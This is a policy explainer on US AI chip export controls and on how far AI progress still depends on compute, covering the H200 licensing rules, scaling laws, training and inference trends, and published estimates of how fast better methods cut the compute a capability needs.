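# Will AI progress keep depending on compute, and what the answer means for chip export controls

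## What do compute export controls restrict, and what are they meant to achieve?

Since October 2022 the United States has required companies to get a government licence before selling the most powerful AI chips to buyers in China. These chips supply compute, the computing power that developers use to build and run AI systems. The policy is based on the theory that compute determines who can build and run the most capable AI, so withholding chips can slow a rival down. This works as long as better AI keeps requiring more compute. If developers learn to get the same results from far fewer chips, a chip shortage will slow the rival less, and for some purposes it may have almost no effect.

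The three inputs to an AI model are compute, algorithms (the model's design and training procedure) and data (the text, images, code and worked problems it learns from). Each can partly substitute for the others, so a developer with a better training method or cleaner data can reach a given level of ability with fewer chips.

Developers use compute in three ways. Training compute is used to produce the model, and developers measure it in FLOP (floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications). Inference compute is used to run the finished model whenever someone gives it a task. Experiment compute is used for trial runs, mostly much smaller than the final one, that show researchers which ideas work. *Beyond Chips*, from the US think tank American Action Forum, similarly defines compute as the resources needed to "train, deploy, and improve AI systems". One chip can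 often do all three jobs, so a government that withholds chips has little control over which job suffers, because the buyer decides how to use the chips it still has.

### Why governments control chips

Compute is easier to restrict than algorithms or data because chips are physical objects that have to be manufactured and shipped, and each can be in only one data centre at a time. An algorithm can cross a border in a published paper or in the memory of an engineer who changes jobs, and anyone with access to a dataset can copy it while the original owner keeps it. The American Action Forum adds that China already has plenty of data, manufacturing capacity and skilled people, which leaves compute as one of the few inputs that are both scarce and controllable through the supply chain.

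That supply chain is concentrated in a few companies. In the last quarter of 2025, according to Stanford figures that the think tank reproduces, chips from US companies provided 96 percent of the world's AI computing capacity: 67 percent came from Nvidia, 18 percent from Google and 11 percent from Amazon. Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, had a small but growing share. These figures show whose chips provide the capacity, not who owns them. Manufacturing is even more concentrated. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the H200, the Nvidia chip at the centre of the recent dispute. ABC News reports in *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) that only a few companies can make such chips and that the special memory the chips need is in short supply. Five firms from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands dominate the market for the machines that chip factories use. Since 2022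 the US government has worked with the Dutch and Japanese governments to keep the most important of those machines from China too, so that Chinese firms cannot make the chips they are unable to buy.

Because chips are countable, officials can set numerical limits, such as a ceiling on performance or a cap on shipments. Chips are easiest to count as they leave the factory. The American Action Forum points out that enforcers cannot yet track chips at scale once the first buyer has them, and smugglers keep moving them into China. Chinese developers can also rent chips in data centres abroad instead of owning them, a practice called remote access that a US rule of November 2026 addresses.

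### The rules from 2022 to 2025

Chris Miller, who wrote the history *Chip War*, traces the first rule, issued in October 2022, to a conclusion by the White House's National Security Council that advanced chips "would drive progress in artificial intelligence". Brookings quotes Miller in *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) and adds that many experts at the time thought language models would keep improving if developers just added more data, compute and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Researchers call the measured form of that relationship a scaling law.

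The 2022 rule restricted chips that had both fast calculation and fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China, the A800 and H800, that kept the fast calculation but had slower links. In October 2023 the government dropped the test for link speed, which brought those versions under the controls. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to fit under the new limits.

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued what became known as the diffusion rule. It extended the licensing system to most of the world, let close allies buy almost freely, and capped the number of chips that most other countries could import. The rule was meant partly to stop China from getting chips through third countries. The Trump administration repealed it in May 2025, before companies had to comply with its main requirements.

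Policy towards China itself changed repeatedly that year. The administration halted exports of the H20 in April and reversed the decision about three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea in October, and on 8 December he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US government. The H200 is much stronger than the H20 but a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which remained barred from sale to China.

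The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the licensing system, turned the announcement into a regulation in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then the bureau had reviewed applications for such chips under a presumption of denial, so that an applicant could expect a refusal. It now reviews them case by case if the chip falls below two limits. One is a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. The other is a "total processing performance" of 21,000, a score that multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For comparison, the 2023 rule had set its main threshold for control at 4,800. The exporter must also meet several conditions:

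- US customers must have enough supply, and production for China must not take factory capacity away from them.
- Shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the volume that US customers have received.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely, and the exporter must list remote users in China and seven other places.
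- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment.

Because of the testing condition, chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan have to pass through the United States, and the government collects its 25 percent as a tariff when they arrive. The bureau also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies that want the same chips for sites outside China.

### What became of the H200 sales

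The new policy allowed large exports on paper. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, which had asked for 3.4 million. The figures come from licence records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of firms it says have military backing.

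Far fewer chips had arrived by July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). The first approved deliveries reached Chinese companies in August. Most of each company's allowance of up to 100,000 chips still had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

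By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wants its companies to depend less on US technology and withheld approval for large imports. In early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting import approval, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in the Reuters report *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Chinese officials had reportedly told firms in July that they could buy fewer than 200,000 in total for training and should prioritize Chinese chips for inference.

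On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed H200-family chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter to 25 October. Kress gave no reason and did not indicate whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Nvidia's $2.4 billion in revenue is hard to reconcile with a Hong Kong stockpile of 600,000 chips, because it comes to $4,000 a chip and an H200 costs many times that. At a price between $25,000 and $40,000, Nvidia would have sold between 60,000 and 100,000 chips in the quarter, which fits much better with several companies receiving 10,000 each. If Kessler was right in July, earlier sales cannot explain the gap. So either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the stockpile as sales, or Reuters' two sources overestimated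 its size. Either way, the number of H200s that entered mainland China with both governments' approval in 2026 was probably around a tenth of the number Washington approved, and perhaps less.

Chinese companies still wanted the chips. By the end of October, sellers on the unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier.

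### Three aims

American officials tend to cite two goals for the controls together, winning the AI race and keeping American AI technology from the Chinese military. A control can achieve one and fail at the other. On 3 December 2026 the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips smuggled to China. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, spoke in his opening statement of "a winner in the race to control machine intelligence", while Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, objected to letting "the Chinese military use America's own AI technology against us" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has given both reasons in a single statement.

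Scott's goal is for American AI to stay ahead of Chinese AI, whatever level either has reached. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote a version of this goal into the H200 rule, whose conditions should ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States. Keeping the lead depends on the compute ratio, which is the leader's compute divided by the follower's, and on how much extra capability that ratio provides. If more compute keeps producing better AI, the lead can last even as AI becomes cheaper to build, because the leader can use the cheaper methods too. If extra compute stops helping much, even a large ratio gives the leader little advantage.

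Another aim is to deny a rival a specific dangerous capability, such as a model that can break into well-defended computer networks or guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Training such a model takes some amount of compute, and denial works only while the rival has less than that amount. Once the rival has enough, denial fails even if the United States has fifty times more.

Officials talk less about another aim, limiting how widely a rival can deploy AI. A country may have an excellent model but too few chips to run it for every company, ministry and army unit that wants it. This aim depends on inference compute, which is determined by how many operations a model needs for each task and how many tasks people have for it. Training compute matters only indirectly.

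Two measures of how methods improve help show how the aims of export controls diverge over time. Software progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a fixed capability, whether from better algorithms or better data. If a model that took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train last year takes 3 × 10^25 this year, software progress is a factor of three a year. Many researchers call this "algorithmic progress", but Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, considers that name misleading because better data may account for most of the gain. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. A developer who still has 9 × 10^25 FLOP, but whose methods have become three times as efficient, can train a model that would have taken 27 × 10^25 FLOP a year earlier.

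Now suppose that a leader can spend 9 × 10^25 FLOP on training and a follower 1 × 10^25, and that a dangerous capability takes 9 × 10^25 today. Software progress runs at a factor of three a year, both sides learn every new method at once, and neither adds chips. In units of 10^25 FLOP:

| | Today | After one year | After two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute the capability takes | 9 | 3 | 1 |
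| Leader's effective compute | 9 | 27 | 81 |
| Follower's effective compute | 1 | 3 | 9 |

After two years the follower can build the dangerous model, so the controls have failed as denial and achieved only a two-year delay. The delay depends heavily on the rate of software progress. With the same ninefold ratio, progress by a factor of ten a year would shorten it to about eleven months, and a factor of 1.5 would lengthen it to more than five years. If the follower also acquires more chips, the delay is shorter in every case.

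In the same table, the leader's relative lead stays constant. It has nine times the follower's effective compute both today and two years later, even though the follower can by then do everything the leader can do today. This result assumes that a new method helps both sides equally. Epoch AI calls that assumption oversimplified, because some methods may save more compute for developers who train at a larger scale.

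In deployment, a follower with a ninth of the leader's chips can run about a ninth as many copies of the same model, in both the first year and the third. If inference took less compute, both sides could run more copies, but the proportion would stay the same. The follower would still benefit if it needed a limited number of copies, as it might for a military planning staff, but would benefit much less if demand kept growing. The follower can also add computing capacity by buying weaker chips that US rules allow. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of one such Nvidia product, the RTX Pro 5500, at a combined list price of over $35 billion.

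## Does AI progress still depend on ever more compute?

So far it does, although the best models have relied on it less than the largest ones. Developers of the largest language models have multiplied their training compute by about five every year since 2020, or by roughly 10,000 in all. That estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), and Epoch AI puts the likely range at four to six. Other measures of compute have grown more slowly:

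| | Growth per year | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute of the largest language models | 5× | since 2020 |
| OpenAI's total computing capacity | about 4× | 2024 and 2025 |
| Cost of the largest training runs | 3.5× | recent trend |
| Capacity of the largest single data centre | about 3.3× | since August 2024 |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | since 2024 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5× | since 2023 |

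The OpenAI row comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the data-centre row converts Epoch AI's finding that the record doubles every seven months. Epoch AI produced every row, partly from company disclosures and analysts' estimates, so a mistake in its methods could affect several rows at once.

The rows are at least consistent with each other. If spending on a training run grows 3.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute as the year before, compute should grow about 5.2-fold a year. But the largest runs have been growing twice as fast as chip sales. That can continue only while top developers take a larger share of the world's chips, use more of their own chips for a single run, or train for longer.

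The fivefold trend also describes the biggest models, which are often not the best ones. In the two and a half years after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Fivefold annual growth would have brought that to about 56 times by the end of the period. So a lot of the progress in those years must have come from something other than bigger final training runs.

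### What a tenfold increase in compute buys

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to training runs of different sizes. In the simplest version, a model's error in predicting the next piece of text is

error = a × C^(−b)

where C is training compute and the researchers estimate a and b from the runs. (Fuller versions add a floor that the error never goes below.) If b is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. The error falls by 11 percent, and the next 11 percent takes another tenfold increase. Developers usually split the extra compute between a larger model and more training text. The number of operations is proportional to both, so a tenfold budget pays for about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much text.

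The formula predicts error on text, and connecting that to useful skills takes further evidence. Meta provided some in 2024 by releasing eight Llama 3 models, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, within eight months. Meta's methods had little time to improve, so differences between the models mostly reflect compute. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used these models to estimate how benchmark scores rise with compute, then predicted the scores of GPT-4.5, which had about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 did as well as predicted, or slightly better. This is a single comparison between two companies' models, but it is evidence against the idea that scaling had stopped working by early 2025.

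Even so, GPT-4.5 was a disappointment. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI probably considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from its competitor Anthropic. Ten times the compute had produced roughly the expected improvement, but Anthropic had found a way to get a bigger one with less compute.

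### Why GPT-5 used less compute and GPT-6 used more

Before GPT-5, OpenAI typically increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-number generation of GPT. If GPT-5 had continued the pattern, its pre-training would have taken about 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer. Instead, OpenAI very likely used less compute to train it in 2025 than it had used for GPT-4.5, and some commentators concluded that scaling was dead.

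Epoch AI's explanation depends on the two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the text in a huge collection. In post-training, developers shape how it behaves and what it is good at. Since about September 2024, they have done much of this through reinforcement learning. The model attempts maths or coding problems many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The resulting "reasoning models" write out long intermediate steps before they answer.

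Until then, developers had typically spent a hundred times more compute on pre-training than on post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let them cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model that would have needed $200 million of pre-training now needs $20 million, while post-training stays at $2 million. The estimate is rough because it draws on limited data and the saving varies by benchmark.

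OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But reinforcement learning takes many trial runs, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and it needs carefully designed problems that take time to produce. Anthropic was ahead in coding and OpenAI was in a hurry, so OpenAI did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model. GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks its whole development, including experiments, probably took more.

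Developers could increase post-training cheaply only because they had spent so little on it before. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, they were able to increase it tenfold every four months. Starting from the old ratio of 100 to 1, and with pre-training held constant:

| | Start | After 4 months | After 8 months | After 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training compute | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
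| Post-training compute | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Total | 101 | 110 | 200 | 1,100 |

The first tenfold increase raises the total by 9 percent, and the third raises it by 450 percent. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that the shortcut would last little more than a year and that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It said a shortage of good training data or reinforcement-learning problems could prove the forecast wrong.

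The forecast was right. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and said it had trained the model in its largest run ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had never used that many in a run before. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that 400,000 GPUs are coming next, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*.

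It is harder to tell whether the old pace is back, because OpenAI gave the number of chips but not the number of operations. A Blackwell GPU can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If 100,000 of them ran for 90 days at 40 percent of that speed, they would do about 8 × 10^26 FLOP, more than the roughly 5 × 10^26 that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, the largest known run before GPT-6. But Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and fivefold yearly growth from there would give about 3 × 10^27 by September 2026. GPT-6 would have reached that level only if OpenAI had both used 8-bit numbers, which double the speed, and trained for about six months. Vladimir Nesov, in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, speculatively puts the biggest pre-training run of 2026 at 1.3 × 10^27 and guesses that it produced Anthropic's Mythos 5. Both estimates suggest that the largest runs are growing again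 but may have fallen behind the fivefold trend.

### Why developers need more compute to run models

In reinforcement learning, the model generates the attempts it learns from, so a large part of the training consists of running the model, or inference. Chips that are good at inference are therefore useful for this part of training. The finished model also needs more compute per answer, because it writes out its reasoning first. The extra compute appears to improve performance. Since the first reasoning models came out, the best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason this way.

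Inference compute can partly replace training compute, since a weaker model may solve a hard problem if it has more time. But a developer pays for training once and for inference with every task. A user with a few thousand important tasks might accept a weaker model that needs ten times as much inference per task, but a company serving a billion people could not easily do that.

Agents, models that work through a task in many steps such as editing files, running programs and checking the results, add much more demand for compute. If an agent's task takes a hundred times as much compute as a chatbot's reply, switching just 1 percent of requests from chat to agent tasks roughly doubles total demand. Long tasks also need more memory bandwidth, because the chip has to read the model's parameters and a stored record of the earlier text for each word or part of a word it generates. That helps explain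 why the Commerce Department's January 2026 rule limits memory bandwidth as well as processing performance.

New chips have improved at running AI agents by more than their raw speed suggests. The capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, is outgrowing supply by a wide margin. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls this pattern a Jevons paradox, in which a resource becomes cheaper to use and people use so much more of it that total spending rises. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

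Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* expects a compute shortage soon if current trends continue, mainly for agents that handle long texts. Prices for the best models would rise, and ordinary users would move to smaller ones. They might lose little, because small models are improving fast enough to soon match today's best. Compute would still limit how many people and companies could use the best model at any given time.

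Developers now use about as much compute to run models as they do for research and training. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between the two in 2025, after using more for research and training in 2024. For Anthropic, Epoch AI infers from press reports that research and training compute cost $4.1 billion in 2025 and inference $2.7 billion, a split of 60 to 40. There is no comparable worldwide estimate, and these two companies may not be typical. The five leading American developers together had the equivalent of about 6 million H100s (an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit) at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that others hold most AI computing capacity.

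The final training run takes only a small part of a leading developer's compute. A Blackwell GPU has roughly the computing power of two and a half H100s, so the GPT-6 cluster was equivalent to about 250,000 H100s. That is a seventh of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026. (The model also drew on many earlier experiments, which take up much of the compute used for research.) A follower with far fewer chips could therefore match a leader's final run by devoting most of them to it for at least a few months. It would have few left for experiments or customers, so a chip shortage limits deployment more than it limits the training of any single model.

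### What could slow the growth

Chip supply is already growing more slowly than training runs. The computing power of chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since. There are hints of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI found that they were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. The computing power of Google's chip shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Memory accounts for 63 percent of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52 percent in early 2024.

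Developers can expand their largest training runs faster than their chip supply for a while by devoting a larger share of their chips to a single run. If a developer's largest run grows fivefold a year and its total capacity grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of that capacity doubles every year. A run that started at one seventh of capacity would use all of it in a little under three years. The developer would probably stop well before that, because each chip added to the run is one fewer for experiments and paying customers.

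Money could run short at about the same time. The big cloud companies were on course to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, according to Axios. Their investment has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out, growing about 1.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected that it would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to borrow or draw on savings to keep expanding. The cost of a training run has grown much faster than their investment. Grok 4 cost about $500 million in 2025, and at 3.5-fold growth a year, a similar leading run would cost about $260 billion in 2030.

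Epoch AI is more optimistic than that sum suggests. It expects training compute and costs to keep growing through 2030, and it concluded in an August 2026 study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. That is plausible for the next year or two, while revenue is rising quickly. Sustaining that growth for the rest of the decade would require either extraordinary revenue or spending a much larger share of all AI investment on the largest runs.

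The evidence that electricity is about to limit growth is weaker. AI chips draw tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. But OpenAI's capacity rose from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and companies can build a gigawatt site in about two years. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Meta plans the equivalent of 3.7 million at Hyperion by January 2028, but if the size of the largest data centre doubled every seven months, it would be near 6 million by then. That gap is only a weak sign of a slowdown, because another company may build something bigger and developers can spread a run over several sites.

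Training runs also have a maximum useful length, because chips and methods keep improving and a developer who starts later can overtake one whose run has gone on too long. Epoch AI puts the sensible maximum at about nine months. Training times have been growing 1.4-fold a year and should reach that limit around 2027, though it could be as early as 2025 or as late as 2029. Without longer runs, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year unless developers added chips faster.

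Any scaling law has diminishing returns, because each further improvement takes a multiple of the compute that came before, so what matters is whether the improvements are still worth the price. The evidence from GPT-6 is mixed. On OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page, it beats the company's previous best model by 58 percent to 37 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, and by 88 percent to 56 on a test of reverse-engineering software. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages many tests, the two models are almost level, at 61.2 and 60.9. OpenAI changed its methods as well as its compute, so even the large gains do not show how much compute alone contributed.

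Nesov expects the largest pre-training runs to grow 15-fold from 2026 to 2028, or about 3.9-fold a year, and 11-fold from 2028 to 2031, or about 2.2-fold a year. Developers would also be running short of new text, which would make the extra compute less useful.

A slowdown of this kind would make the lead from a given compute ratio last longer. In the earlier example, where neither side added chips, a ninefold ratio put the leader two years ahead. If both sides' training compute instead grows fivefold a year, with the same threefold software progress, the follower's effective compute grows 15-fold a year and reaches the leader's present level in about ten months. If training compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, that takes 13 months.

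## How fast do better methods cut the compute an AI capability needs?

Better methods and data probably cut the training compute needed for a fixed capability several-fold a year, but most published estimates of this software progress range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year. The earlier examples assumed threefold, which put a follower with a ninth of the leader's compute two years behind. At sixtyfold, the follower would be just over six months behind.

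Policy papers quote different parts of this range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international panel of experts, gives two- to sixfold. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives threefold to sixtyfold, and warns that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible once a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. How soon that might happen depends heavily on the rate. A card that sustains 10^14 operations per second does about 3 × 10^21 in a year. If a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP today, the requirement would fall to the card's level in about nine years at threefold, four and a half at tenfold and two and a half at sixtyfold. (This assumes that the trend lasts that long and that the model fits in the card's memory.)

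### Two OpenAI models five years apart

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and a small model, gpt-oss-20b, in 2025. Both took about the same amount of compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, so methods improved over those five years.

To measure how much compute better methods save, researchers have to work out how much the older methods would have needed to reach the newer score, since comparing models at equal compute does not show this directly. Epoch AI describes a way to do this using OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models, whose MMLU scores rise with pre-training compute. Researchers can find the compute at which that curve reaches gpt-oss-20b's score, then divide it by the compute gpt-oss-20b used. The resulting saving is about 40-fold to 4,000-fold over the whole period between the two releases, or twofold to fivefold a year.

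Even this simple comparison could be wrong in either direction. OpenAI's methods improved from one GPT model to the next, so some of the gains along the curve came from software rather than compute, which makes the estimate too low. But gpt-oss-20b reasons at length before it answers, so some of its advantage over GPT-3 comes from extra inference compute. The comparison leaves that compute out, which pushes the estimate up.

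### Fitting a line through the cheapest models

Larger studies need three facts about each model: its training compute, its capability and its release date. The simpler of the two main methods goes like this:

1. Choose a score on a benchmark or index.
2. Go through the models in order of release and keep each one that reached the score with less training compute than any model before it.
3. Plot the compute of those models against their release dates, with compute on a logarithmic scale, and fit a straight line. The slope gives the yearly saving.
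4. Repeat for other scores and combine the slopes.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applies this method to models from 2023 to 2025, using compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. A weighted average of the slopes implies that the compute needed falls about sixtyfold a year, halving every two months. The median slope implies a sixteenfold fall each year.

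As a check, MIRI compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and performed better with about a tenth of the training compute. A tenfold reduction in that time is equivalent to fortyfold a year. But the newer model costs more to run, despite being smaller, because it writes many more tokens per answer.

The method can give badly wrong results when a line has few models on it, and none of MIRI's main lines has more than eight. One of them implies that the compute needed falls 30,000-fold a year. It starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with an enormous amount of compute. About a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less. Anthropic had better methods than xAI, so the line reflects a difference between two companies rather than progress over time. Epoch AI gives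 a more extreme example. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and roughly matched it with about a fifth of the compute, and a fivefold saving every month would be 240-million-fold a year.

Such outliers explain only part of the result. Without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, another model that used a lot of compute, the weighted average falls from nearly 60 to 44, while the median stays at 16. The median is the better guide because a single outlier barely changes it.

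### Fitting a statistical model

The other method fits one formula relating compute, capability and time to all the models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied it to 231 models from 2012 to 2023 in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a scaling law that predicts a model's error on text from its number of parameters and the amount of text it was trained on. They then let the value of each parameter and each piece of text grow every year, and estimated how fast it had to grow to fit the data.

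The most widely quoted estimate is still that the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold saving each year, which most people round to three, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. The estimate covers only pre-training, and only the period before reasoning models.

Text error says little about newer skills, and individual benchmarks become too easy within a few years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale for 179 models. They then used the formula

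capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where ln is the natural logarithm, k measures how much capability extra compute buys, and b measures the quality of a model's methods and data. To find k, they needed models that differed in compute but not in methods, and they had enough data on three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. With k fixed, they could calculate b for every other model, and among the leading ones it rose by 0.297 a year. A rise of 0.297 in b lets ln(compute) fall by 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.77, with no loss of capability. That is a saving of e^1.77, or about sixfold a year.

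The estimated saving depends heavily on which Llama family is used to calculate k. It is fivefold with the first Llama family, fourfold with Llama 2 and twentyfold with Llama 3.1. Extra compute seems to have improved capability less in the Llama 3.1 family, so the formula attributes more of the industry's progress to better methods. Ho and colleagues could not explain why that family was different. Their full range of estimates runs from no saving to a fiftyfold saving.

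*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures capability by time horizon instead, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that an AI agent completes in half of its attempts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or grew 3.3-fold a year. The paper finds that among models built with the same methods, the time horizon rises roughly with the 0.45th power of training compute. With unchanged methods, 3.3-fold growth would therefore have required about 14 times as much compute each year, because 14^0.45 is about 3.3. Training compute grew only about 4.5-fold a year, so better methods account for the remaining factor of roughly three. The paper's own estimate, calculated from individual models, is 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 percent interval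 of 1.9 to 37.

Anson Ho, lead author on both the 2024 and 2025 studies, reviewed all this evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. Ho's best guess was that better methods, including post-training, cut the compute needed tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of twofold to fiftyfold. Ho warned that the numbers might be different on another day. In the last column of the table, the follower again has a ninth of the leader's compute and neither side adds chips.

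| | Saving per year | Interval | Time to match the leader's present level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95%) | 27 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3.5× | 1.9–37× (95%) | 21 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 1–50× (across Llama families) | 15 months |
| Anson Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10× | 2–50× (80%) | 11 months |
| MIRI, median slope | 16× | not given | 10 months |
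| MIRI, overall expectation | 20× | 2–200× (80%) | 9 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | not given | 6 months |

Ho's interval alone allows a delay of anything from seven months to a little over three years.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

These studies don't all measure the same thing. MIRI's measures catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed to repeat an existing achievement falls. A developer who is catching up already knows that the goal is reachable and can often train on the outputs of the model that got there first (distillation). MIRI includes the compute this saves, while Ho and colleagues' 2025 estimate excludes models they knew to be distilled. The catch-up rate matters more to a government trying to deny a rival a dangerous capability, because the rival will use every shortcut available. It is a weaker guide to how fast the leader can move ahead with the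 same chips.

The statistical models also make a doubtful assumption about developers. One of Ho's papers assumes that every company has equally good methods at a given date, but some are well ahead of others. If the companies with the best methods also train the largest models, the formula can attribute gains from software to compute. The bias can also go the other way. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate.

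Developers increasingly tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks, so a newer, smaller model may match an older one on tests without being as useful. Ho thinks this should lower the estimates slightly. Post-training is a bigger gap in the evidence, because companies publish little about how much compute they spend on it. Anthropic has estimated its yearly efficiency gain at threefold, but it called the estimate informal and gave no reasoning.

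Controlled comparisons give much lower rates. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants use eight H100s to train a small language model to a fixed level of error as fast as they can. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates from the records that the compute needed fell 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026, with the data and model size fixed. Including improvements in the choice and use of data raises the estimate to about 2.2-fold a year.

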